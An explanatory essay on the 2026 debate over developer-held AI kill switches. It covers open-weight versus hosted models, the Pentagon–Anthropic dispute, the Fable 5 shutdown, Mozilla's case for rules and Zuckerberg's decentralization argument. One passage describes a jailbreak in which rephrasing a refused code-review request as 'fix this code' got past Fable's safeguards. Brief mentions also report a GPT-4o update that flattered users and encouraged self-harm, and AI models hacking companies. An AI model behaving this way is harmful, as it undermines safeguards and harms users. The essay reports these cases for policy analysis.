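# Open-Source and Decentralization Arguments Against Developer-Held AI Kill Switches

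## What a developer-held kill switch is and which models can have one

A developer-held kill switch is an AI developer's power to stop all use of a model after releasing it, whether by its own decision or under orders. Supporters see this power as a protection because it lets someone withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. Opponents object that it gives the developer control over everyone who has come to depend on the model, and that someone will eventually misuse it. The dispute has a technical basis, because a developer has this power over only some models and permanently loses it over any model it publishes for download.

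A developer-held kill switch is usually just the developer's ordinary control over the computers that run its model, not a dedicated button. Shutting the model off is one of several uses of that control. This section therefore starts with what a model physically is and where it sits when someone uses it.

### Weights, and the path of a request

A large AI model is one or more files of numbers called weights. Training sets their values, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that over 100 experts helped to prepare, describes weights as the parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. The model does nothing until a program loads the weights onto chips and does the arithmetic, and whoever runs that program decides whether it keeps running.

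Users of a hosted model never receive the file containing its weights, so they can't keep using it without the developer. They reach it only through servers controlled by the developer or a licensed cloud company, which is how OpenAI and Anthropic sell their leading models. Suppose an accountant asks a hosted model to check a spreadsheet formula. Her laptop sends the text to a server, along with a login or key that identifies her account. A program there checks the key and rejects the request if the developer has closed the account. Often a filter then scans the text for signs of misuse, and it may block this request but let the next one through. Another program then passes the text to the machines that hold the model's weights. At this stage, the developer can use the simplest form of kill switch, which is to take the model out of service so that every customer's requests for it fail within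 moments. If the model is still in service, the machines compute an answer, a second filter may check it, and the answer goes back to her laptop.

According to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, this central position lets a developer check who its customers are, monitor for misuse, enforce its rules, and patch or withdraw a model. Their example is OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version without users having to install anything.

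An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models open source, although the developer may keep the training code and data private. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot now compete with closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Now suppose the accountant's firm uses one of these. Someone there copies the file from a public site such as Hugging Face onto the firm's own server and loads it with freely available software. The accountant's text goes from her laptop to that server and back. She has no account with the developer, which may not know that the firm exists, and her requests never pass through the developer's computers, so the developer cannot refuse them. The model would still work if the firm disconnected the server from the internet.

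If the developer later finds a flaw in a model whose weights it has published, it can release a corrected version and urge people to switch, but it cannot make them. With a hosted model, Bengio and colleagues note, the host can give a fix to everyone at once. A developer can also recall a hosted model, which means withdrawing it after release so that users can no longer run it, but it cannot recall published weights. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. The company could roll back GPT-4o, but it had no way to reverse the release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. Nobody knows how many working copies those downloads have produced, and Casper and colleagues stress how hard it is to trace where the copies go and what people do with them.

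### The range of control

Bengio and colleagues sort models into seven levels of access, from those that no outsider can use to those released with their weights, data and code and no restrictions. A kill switch depends on who holds a working copy of the model, so several of these levels can be treated as one. A chat app, a programming interface and a service that lets customers adjust the model are different products to a customer, but all three usually leave the weights on servers that the developer controls.

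| Where the weights are | Who can stop all use | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| On the developer's own servers | The developer | Technical control over every request |
| On a licensed cloud's servers | The cloud company, or the developer with its cooperation | A contract, and whatever technical control the contract gives it |
| Inside a customer's closed systems | The customer, for its own installation only | A contract, and the choice of what to offer next |
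| With anyone who downloads them under a restrictive licence | Nobody | A legal claim against users who break the terms |
| With anyone, free to copy | Nobody | The choice of what to publish next |

The middle rows cause confusion because a model can be closed in the usual sense while its developer has no switch. The best evidence comes from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic supplied the US military with Claude Gov, versions of its Claude model for national-security users, on condition that nobody used them for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted the conditions removed. Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security* quotes a court filing in which the Pentagon argued that Anthropic might disable the technology or alter its behaviour during military operations if the company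 felt that someone had crossed its red lines. A customer can evidently regard a switch as a hazard even when nobody has used it or shown that it exists.

In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the judge accepted as undisputed that Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the military had deployed it, or see what military users typed. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had only a monitor that recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not read and which had no effect on the model. Only the contract prevented the two forbidden uses. Anthropic was the plaintiff and had good reason to play down its own control, but the government offered nothing to rebut its evidence and by August 2026 had backed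 away from the claim of a back door. A developer that keeps its weights secret therefore has a kill switch only if it also runs the machines or has some control over whoever does.

On 25 September 2026 a second court, the federal appeals court in Washington, attributed more power to Anthropic than the first had. It ruled two to one, under a different statute, that the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic's products. According to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the majority held that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design so that it would not perform functions the Pentagon considered necessary. Anthropic had told the judges that it had no remote kill switch. The majority answered, in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), that the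 company shapes Claude's behaviour through training in each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use systems that "remain trapped in amber".

That is a real power, but it differs from a kill switch because it takes effect only when the customer moves to a new version. A customer can avoid it by keeping the old one. The Pentagon also had some defence against it. Evidence before the California court indicated that the Pentagon and the cloud companies tested every new Claude model before approving it for operational use. Developers of open-weight models have a weaker form of this power. They can stop publishing models or publish ones their users dislike, but people who hold the earlier weights can keep running them and train them further without the developer.

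Many open-weight models come with licence conditions, and Bengio and colleagues cite the restrictive terms of Meta's Llama models as one reason why "open source" is usually the wrong name for such models. When a user breaks the terms, the developer can treat the licence as ended and sue. A large company with a legal department will probably comply. An anonymous user, or one in a country whose courts will not help the developer, can keep using the model because the weights still work. A developer that lets anyone copy and use the weights without restriction has no licence breach to sue over.

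### Stopping one copy and stopping all of them

Anyone running a copy of an open-weight model can always stop that copy by closing the program, cutting the power or deleting the file. A hospital with such a model on its own server, for example, needs no permission to shut it down. But once the weights are published, nobody has the power to stop all the copies. The common claim that nobody can switch off an open-weight model is false if taken literally, because it confuses the power to stop one copy with the power to stop them all.

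Some shutdowns affect more than one copy of a model but not every copy. A cloud company that offers an open-weight model can drop it, and its customers then have to find another host or run the model themselves. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove the model's files. Bengio and colleagues consider such takedowns a significant barrier to casual misusers, though a determined person can still find a copy that someone has saved or posted elsewhere.

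Local shutdown also works on hosted models. For example, on 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, then suspended all Anthropic models on its shared AI service; the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude; and the leadership of the Department of Homeland Security called for firewall blocks to keep its staff from Anthropic's tools. These measures didn't require Anthropic's help or switch Claude off for anyone outside those offices.

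An order of that kind would work just as well against an open-weight model, because the government was addressing its own employees, who could carry it out. To shut a model down for everyone, a government needs to order someone who has the power to do it. The company running the servers has that power over a hosted model, but nobody has it over a published one, so the government would have to pursue each holder of a copy or find some other point of control. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks that export controls can still work at such points, even though the developer loses control on publication.

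### Who can cause a shutdown

The developer can shut off a model on its own judgement, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A government can also order it to do so. In June 2026 a US export-control directive led Anthropic to disable two of its models for all customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes this step as recalling a model. A court could get the same result with an injunction, such as in a lawsuit over harm that a model had caused. The courts in the Pentagon dispute were deciding how far the government may go in shutting out a supplier, and neither ordered a model shut off.

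An intruder who gained an operator's privileges on the developer's systems could also take a model out of service without authority, or copy its weights. After a theft, the developer's switch would still work on its own servers but not on the stolen copy, which the developer could no more recall than a published model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers. A developer can therefore stop all use of a hosted model only while it controls every copy of the weights.

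### The parties to the dispute

The case against developer-held switches comes mainly from four groups: Meta, which has published the weights of its Llama models; Andreessen Horowitz, a Californian venture-capital firm that invests in AI companies; Mozilla and aligned advocates, who come out of the open-source software movement; and writers on defensive acceleration, or d/acc. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, set out d/acc as a programme for speeding up technologies that defend people and spread power.

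The other side consists of safety researchers at universities, government institutes and non-profit organisations who study the risks of releases that nobody can reverse. The two sides' views overlap, however. Casper and colleagues, who are among these safety researchers, list the decentralization of power as a benefit of open weights.

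## The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Mozilla's argument that the switch needs rules

Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June 2026 and switched it off for everyone on the night of 12 June, together with a related model, Mythos 5, after receiving a letter from the US Commerce Department. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that no government had previously enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Mozilla's main contribution to the dispute over kill switches is a response to this shutdown.

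### From the launch to the return

The two models have the same underlying capabilities. Anthropic considered Mythos too good at hacking to sell to the public, so it gave the model only to vetted organisations. Fable was the public version, with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. The government was already uneasy about the models and the company. About two weeks earlier, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials had threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that it had given Mythos to a foreign organisation with what the White House called direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the company had not needed the threat to end that access.

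On Thursday 11 June Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives a timeline of what followed. Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said that at 1 p.m. Washington time the government gave it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a national-security threat, which the government did not describe. The models were still running when the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

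News Times (2026), citing a copy seen by Bloomberg, reported that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. It did not tell Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everybody and left its less powerful models running.

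Many security professionals objected at once. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter dated Sunday 14 June that asked the government to reverse the order. The letter stayed open for signatures, and the count rose from over 40 on Sunday evening (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) to about 100 on Monday (Kahn, *Fix this code*, 2026) and nearly 150 on Tuesday (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). The signatories argued that other models had similar abilities and that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders. They also asked that officials in future consult industry and academia, make rules democratically, enforce them openly with time for companies to fix faults, and restrict no more than public safety requires (Defense One, *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s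 AI model*, 2026).

The government withdrew its order, which one jailbreak had prompted, in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of named organisations using Mythos 5. Fable stayed off until 1 July, the day after the department lifted the controls on both models. By then, the order had led Anthropic to agree to look for security risks and deal with them, to report malicious activity, and to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Lutnick said the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments or circumstances changed.

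### The disputed jailbreak

The government's public case came largely from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. As Rozenshtein summarises it, a trusted partner demonstrated a serious jailbreak, officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw Fable, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control office, told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's AI testing unit, when pressed on who had done the analysis.

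Anthropic answered that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the demonstration it reviewed had uncovered a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also said that a general standard of recalling models over such findings would halt nearly all new releases by frontier developers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this account, because it makes its money from access to hosted models and had confidentially filed to go public earlier that month.

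Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic asked to review Amazon's report, said the researchers gave Fable code with known vulnerabilities and asked it to review the code for security issues, which it refused to do. When they asked it to "fix this code" instead, it wrote patches. They then manually turned its output into scripts that could test those patches. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses. Moussouris thought that trying to block this would mainly make the model less useful to defenders. She was not neutral, since Anthropic had chosen her and she signed the open letter, but her account explains how a jailbreak could be real and still reveal little that was new.

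The two sides disagreed more about how much the Amazon researchers' work mattered than about what the researchers had done. They had no common scale for judging this, as Anthropic acknowledged when it later proposed a framework for rating jailbreaks and noted that the industry and governments had not agreed on one. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, which would have considerably strengthened the government's case. According to Fortune (2026), however, the basis for that suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said that the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations.

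### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Anthropic received an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Kessler's office, uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally come before a new regulation. Kessler told the House committee that these letters also do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that BIS has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China.

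Most of the legal doubt arises because Fable stayed on the computers that ran it and only its answers travelled, whereas a chip sold to China leaves the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis for companies that might receive similar orders, identifies two legal grounds in the order. One is a regulation on exports that might serve foreign military intelligence. It concerns specific countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered every foreign national, including Canadians and Anthropic's own foreign engineers. The other is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members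 from both parties asked whether the Commerce Department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the Act requires for using this power.

Even if one of these grounds covers the models themselves, the government still has to show that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner counts as exporting it to that person's country, even when this happens inside the United States. But Fable was a hosted model, so its users received neither the weights nor the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as releasing it. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using software remotely in the cloud is not an export. In January 2026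 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that Congress thought BIS lacked that power.

The government could reply that access amounts to release because of distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay finds the argument weak because the deemed-export rule excludes the compiled form of ordinary software, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests instead that an answer that helps somebody build a cyberattack might itself be controlled technology, but the letter named the two models and no particular kind of answer. He still considers the legal framework plausible on its face and thinks it fits the weights best. But a control on the weights alone would have restricted some of Anthropic's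 foreign employees and would not have affected ordinary users.

Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict access through a chatbot or programming interface at all, Gizmodo reported. If he is right, Anthropic shut out its customers to comply with an order that did not legally require it to. But Anthropic could turn the models off in an evening, faced criminal penalties if it wrongly left them on, and could not get a court to interpret the letter that night. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, eleven days after the cutoff, and the department lifted the order a week later.

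Export rules treat published software differently, and inno3's *Fable & Mythos, Export Control, and the Case for Openness* argues that they in principle do not cover a model that is complete and free for anyone to download. It therefore recommends open models as protection against sudden orders. inno3 is a French consultancy that works on open source, so it has a professional interest in that advice. Even if its reading of the law is wrong, the developer could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

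### Krikorian's case for governing the switch

Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, responded within days. Mozilla is a non-profit foundation that promotes open-source AI and owns the company that makes the Firefox browser. It had been using an early version of Mythos to find bugs in Firefox, so it had a stake in keeping access.

In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian considers the models' hacking ability real and is inclined to believe the people who saw the government's briefings. He objects first to the method of the shutdown. Ten days earlier, the White House had chosen a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release and had disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Krikorian saw this as a step in the right direction. The administration then bypassed its own framework and used export controls, which he calls the fastest and least answerable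 instrument it had.

He argues that the shutdown order could gain some time, which has value, but could not remove the danger. An export control works only on something that exists in one place, and he says similar abilities were already appearing in other companies' models. The order also took a tool away from people who were repairing vulnerable software.

Krikorian's central objection is that the public could not judge the decision. The government had published no technical finding and no threshold that Fable had crossed. Nobody outside had reviewed the decision, and there was no procedure for contesting its scope. His example is the dispute over the jailbreak. Anthropic described a narrow flaw shared by other models, while Sacks said the company had refused to patch it. Krikorian writes that these accounts cannot both be true, but they can, because a company might refuse to patch a flaw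 it considers trivial, particularly if patching would make the product worse. He is right, however, that outsiders could not tell how serious the flaw was, and the decision depended on that.

He concludes from this that the switch needed governing, not the model. Developers and governments have built an elaborate system of tests and reviews for turning models on, he argues, but turning one off took a single letter. Before anyone can do it again, he wants a stated threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision, and independent checks on whether it was sound.

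That line is more absolute than the rest of the essay. Krikorian supports pre-release review of frontier models, and so already thinks that models need governing. The essay supports a more modest claim, that the power to withdraw a model needs at least as much scrutiny as the decision to release it.

### The 2023 statement and Mozilla's view of regulation

Mozilla had made a related argument almost three years earlier. In October 2023, around the time of the British government's AI Safety Summit, it organised an open letter called the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. The *Joint Statement* acknowledges that people can abuse openly available models, but says that they can abuse proprietary ones too, and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. It calls the belief that tight proprietary control is the only protection from large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at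 worst", and warns that hasty regulation can concentrate power.

The statement eventually gathered 1,821 signatures. The signatories included Yann LeCun of Meta, Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz, and Krikorian, who was not yet listed under Mozilla. They stated in the text that they held different views on how to manage and release open-source AI. The statement does not cover kill switches. Krikorian took from it the belief that outsiders must be able to check the people who control AI, which in 2023 meant inspecting the models. In 2026 he applied that belief to a government's reasons for withdrawing a model.

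The statement also calls for regulators to have better tools for monitoring large AI systems, and Mozilla has kept asking for public rules since. Mozilla Foundation's *Sign the Petition* calls for enforceable regulations and rejects industry self-regulation. Most of the investors who defend open-weight models are less enthusiastic about public oversight. But Mozilla itself tends to be more cautious about rules that would affect the publication of models. In March 2024 Mozilla (2024) joined the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, in urging the White House and Congress to exercise "great caution" before regulating the publication of open models. That August Mozilla (2024) warned that SB 1047, a Californian bill on frontier models, might seriously harm open-source development.

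Other advocates have also demanded published rules. The government wrote a framework for reviewing frontier models. It reportedly finished the document in early August but declined to publish it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups asked President Trump to release it. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret but argued that the public should know the standards officials could use to deny it access to a model. They also feared that a framework shown only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source laboratories. The signatories include the Center for Democracy and Technology and Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group that defends open-source AI, but not Mozilla.

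### Whether rules would be enough

Taken at his word, Krikorian objects only to a switch without rules. Congress could pass a law that met all four of his demands, and Fable would still have an off switch. When Anthropic announced the shutdown, it said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power days before the letter arrived. A leading advocate of openness and a leading seller of closed models are therefore asking for nearly the same law. Their agreement is poor evidence for publishing weights, because rules about who may use a switch are useful only for models that have one.

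Krikorian also raises a more radical objection in the essay, calling the decision to close access a "single point of failure". Good procedure does not fix this, because a panel of independent reviewers could make a mistake, or an intruder could reach the controls without approval. He also quotes a national-security memo in which the administration insists that no company should be able to disable an AI system on which the military depends, and argues that the government had just done much the same thing to civilians. Taken to its conclusion, this objection is an argument for models that nobody can recall, though Krikorian does not say so.

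His four demands also leave open what happens in an emergency. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks said, a right to contest the order before it took effect would have left the model available to attackers for days or weeks. The law usually handles this by letting officials act first and making them justify themselves soon afterwards. In a letter published by the Office of Sen. Gillibrand (2026), five senators asked about the standards for emergency action, the deadlines for decisions, and how an affected company could submit evidence or appeal. With rules on these points, Anthropic might still have lost its models on 12 June, but it would have known what it had to prove to get them back. Instead, the two sides negotiated in private for eighteen days.

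The hardest objection to answer is that rules already existed. If the Harvard essay is right, export law did not give the Commerce Department the power it used, yet the models still went offline. A published threshold would have given a judge a standard for reviewing the order, but only if someone had sued, and Anthropic chose to comply and negotiate. One person familiar with the matter predicted to Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House". Kessler seemed to rely on the same effect when he told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit their models if they did not follow the voluntary process. Rules restrain the holder of a switch only if someone is willing and able to enforce them quickly, and nobody did so in June.

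Krikorian's demands apply to the government, but developers use the same switch on their own authority. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025 without having to meet a public threshold or hear an appeal. It would be strange to require a hearing before a company could undo a bad update. But a developer that withdrew a model to punish a customer or please a politician would raise all of Krikorian's concerns about officials, and his essay proposes no rule for that case.

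### People who do not want to depend on the switch

Fight for the Future (2026) asks for more than a fair procedure. On 10 August 2026, it responded to a manifesto by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, by agreeing with him about open-source AI and decentralization, though it plainly dislikes him. Matt Lane, its senior policy counsel, argued that everyone needs capable open systems, partly for self-defence. If attackers can use AI to break into voting systems or benefits offices, he argued, the public must be able to study and counter those attacks. Lane also wanted people to be able to examine and control the systems they use, which no appeal process for a hosted model would allow.

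But Lane did not think that publishing weights was enough either. He suspected Meta of copying Google's strategy with Android, which was to give the phone operating system away, win the market, and then add parts that only the company controls. The statement says that if everybody who uses AI ends up running Meta's, "then we will have lost", even if the model is fully open source. On this view, a company can hold too much power over its users even if it can't switch anything off, and the remedy is many competing developers.

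In Europe, the shutdown confirmed an old worry about depending on American technology. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports several politicians' reactions. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure that they control. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said that Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government can switch off overnight. In Britain, the MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable. The article also cites official estimates that the EU relies on other countries for more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing. The French AI and Digital Council concluded in *Dependence Day* (2026) that the kill switch was no longer hypothetical.

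Krikorian's reforms would help these users only a little. A published American threshold would make the next cutoff easier to predict, but the US government, which does not answer to European voters, would still set it. A hospital in Lyon that wants to be sure of keeping its model needs a European supplier or its own copy. Both require computing power, and Nolan cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States and China together control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Nine days before the shutdown, the European Commission proposed a law intended to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, but the Commission had not settled how to pay for its wider technology plans.

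The most capable models that a foreign government cannot switch off are often Chinese. The five senators warned that unpredictable American orders would push customers towards these models, and noted that the share price of one Chinese laboratory on a US trade blacklist roughly doubled after the suspension. That rise reflects investors' expectations and does not show how many customers actually moved. A downloaded Chinese model would keep working for a European hospital or ministry after another letter like the one of 12 June, but the senators also listed risks they associate with such models, including censorship and espionage.

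## Meta's argument that wide distribution keeps power in balance

Mark Zuckerberg objects to central control of AI more broadly than Krikorian, who wanted rules for whoever can switch a model off. He thinks no small group should be the only one with the strongest AI, whatever rules it follows. He made the case on 10 August 2026 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of about 6,500 words on "superintelligence", meaning AI that exceeds human ability. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control*, he said centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks others were discussing.

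The essay never mentions kill switches or recall, although it came out two months after the Fable shutdown. It still matters to the dispute, because if wide distribution keeps people safe, a developer's power to withdraw a model from everybody at once looks like a weakness.

### From conflicting values to wide distribution

Zuckerberg's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People's values conflict, and they disagree about how to trade one good thing against another.
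2. A single superintelligence would have to favour some of those values over others, so it could not be benevolent to everyone, however carefully its makers had designed it.
3. People and institutions with competing interests check one another, as they do in democratic government and in markets, unless one of them becomes far stronger than the rest.
4. Any person, company, government or AI that alone controlled superintelligence would be far stronger than the rest.
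5. The safest course is therefore to give superintelligence to as many people as possible, so that the balance of power favours individuals.

He considers the "most dangerous scenario" to be one in which leading labs train powerful models and keep them for themselves, because no other system could then check those models. He thinks this holds even if the labs are sincere in giving safety as their reason.

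People's values do conflict. Zuckerberg's example is a leading model that refused to help draft a school's letter to prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. Parents disagree about testing, and a company that settled the question for all of them would be overstepping. But the restrictions that safety researchers care about most concern things like building a biological weapon, which nearly everyone wants to prevent, whatever their other values. A developer can refuse those requests without imposing a contested view of the good life on anybody. Zuckerberg himself accepts that AI needs "important legal and safety boundaries". The disagreement is over how far these should reach and who can enforce them, and the diversity of human values doesn't settle either question.

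Much more depends on whether competing powers check one another. Casey Newton, a technology columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, attacks this idea in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* with an analogy from the TV series *House of the Dragon*. While one ruling family has all the dragons, it imposes a brutal peace. When the family splits and both sides have dragons, they fight a ruinous civil war. A fantasy series isn't evidence about AI, but the analogy points to a condition that Zuckerberg leaves unstated. Rivals with the same weapon restrain each other only if they can defend themselves against it, or at least identify an attacker and retaliate. Newton complains that Zuckerberg never explains in his essay how wide distribution would deal with irreversible harm, such as an engineered pandemic.

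The argument also assumes that each agent (an AI that carries out tasks for someone) does what its user wants. If it doesn't, handing out a billion agents gives power to the agents rather than to people. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the AI safety non-profit Future of Life Institute, replied along these lines. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, report that he pointed to at least three recent occasions when AI models, including Meta's own, had hacked other companies, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something exponentially smarter. Aguirre wants governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development, which would stop new hosted models as well as downloadable ones.

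Zuckerberg answers that people won't trust agents with sensitive tasks if the agents work against them. He reasons that by the time billions of people are using and scrutinising such agents, developers will have solved how to align them with individuals' interests. In a post on X the following month, Zuckerberg (2026) added that legal liability pushes developers in the same direction. Both incentives are real, but widespread use shows only that people trust an agent, and they can be wrong. OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o to a very large number of people before withdrawing it.

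### The lawyer and the hacker

Zuckerberg illustrates the balance with thought experiments. In one, only one person has a superintelligent lawyer, which gives that person an unfair advantage in court, even when wrong on the merits. Zuckerberg expects that if everyone had one, justice would become fairer and more efficient than it is today, when one side often has more skill and money than the other.

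This is plausible for courts, because the two sides argue under shared rules before a judge who can enforce a decision on the loser. If their lawyers are roughly equal, the merits decide more cases. But Zuckerberg's own plan for distributing AI works against that equality. Meta would offer free versions to billions of people and auction extra computing power. A landlord with a large budget could then buy far more work from its AI lawyer than a tenant could. The tenant might still be much better off than now, which would be a good reason to support wide access, but the landlord would keep its advantage.

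In his cybersecurity example, Zuckerberg imagines that only one person has superintelligent hacking ability and can break into almost any system. If everybody had the same ability, he argues, all systems would be more secure than they are today, because the AI would help to harden and update them. No judge decides between attacker and defender here, so equal ability protects a hospital only if somebody fixes its software before an attacker finds the flaw. Many organisations are slow to install such fixes.

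Zuckerberg partly allows for this. He thinks the claim will be definitively true once AI has made most of the world's code verifiably secure, and until then he wants frontier developers to commit engineers to helping the government protect critical infrastructure. The thought experiment therefore describes the outcome he expects. Whether wide access helps attackers more than defenders before then is an empirical question, and the answer may be different for biology, where the equivalent of a software update is a vaccine that someone must develop, manufacture and give to people.

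### Exceptions for defenders, biology and the board

Zuckerberg's essay describes a society in which defenders always have more power and resources than the bad actors they keep in check, so he is not proposing equal power for everyone. Defenders would have more computing power to run the same models, and in some cases they would also have more advanced models. He wants developers to provide the government with technical staff and intermediate checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) so that officials can start repairing weak systems before the public gets the finished model. He also allows that the government might need an advantage in using advanced systems for some period.

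These are sensible suggestions, but they weaken the claim that safety comes from distribution. Someone has to decide who counts as a defender and how long the head start lasts, and until it ends the public cannot use equally strong models to check the people who have them. Anthropic made the same kind of choice when it restricted Mythos. Zuckerberg could reply that a short head start is very different from keeping a model private for good. He warns that a policy slowing American releases by even a month could endanger the country's lead over foreign developers. Yet he also writes that taking more time may be safer when American labs are further ahead, and in his September post he said proudly that Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security. So his objection to withholding models must depend on how long the developer withholds them and what it does with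 them during that time.

He says he is uncertain about biological and chemical weapons. Bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades, he notes, and this has rarely become a significant problem, perhaps because it pays less than cybercrime. He would rather restrict physical materials than knowledge, and he wants regulators to approve new treatments faster. If harmful examples emerge, he says, "we should adjust our strategy". Because nobody can recall published weights, adjusting the strategy later would help much less with the open models that the essay praises than with hosted ones.

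Zuckerberg also says that no one, including him, should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed. Meta's independent board will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, covers chemical and biological dangers, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The essay acknowledges that Meta is founder-controlled. A founder with enough votes can normally replace directors, so the board is a weaker check than an outside regulator would be. The board could still stop a bad release if it acted before publication.

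### What Meta has released

Zuckerberg made the argument about power before the essay, in a July 2024 letter called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, when Meta was publishing the weights of its Llama models. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes his claim that open source would ensure that power "isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". But he also said on a podcast that year that it might not be safe to open a model after a significant change in capabilities. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

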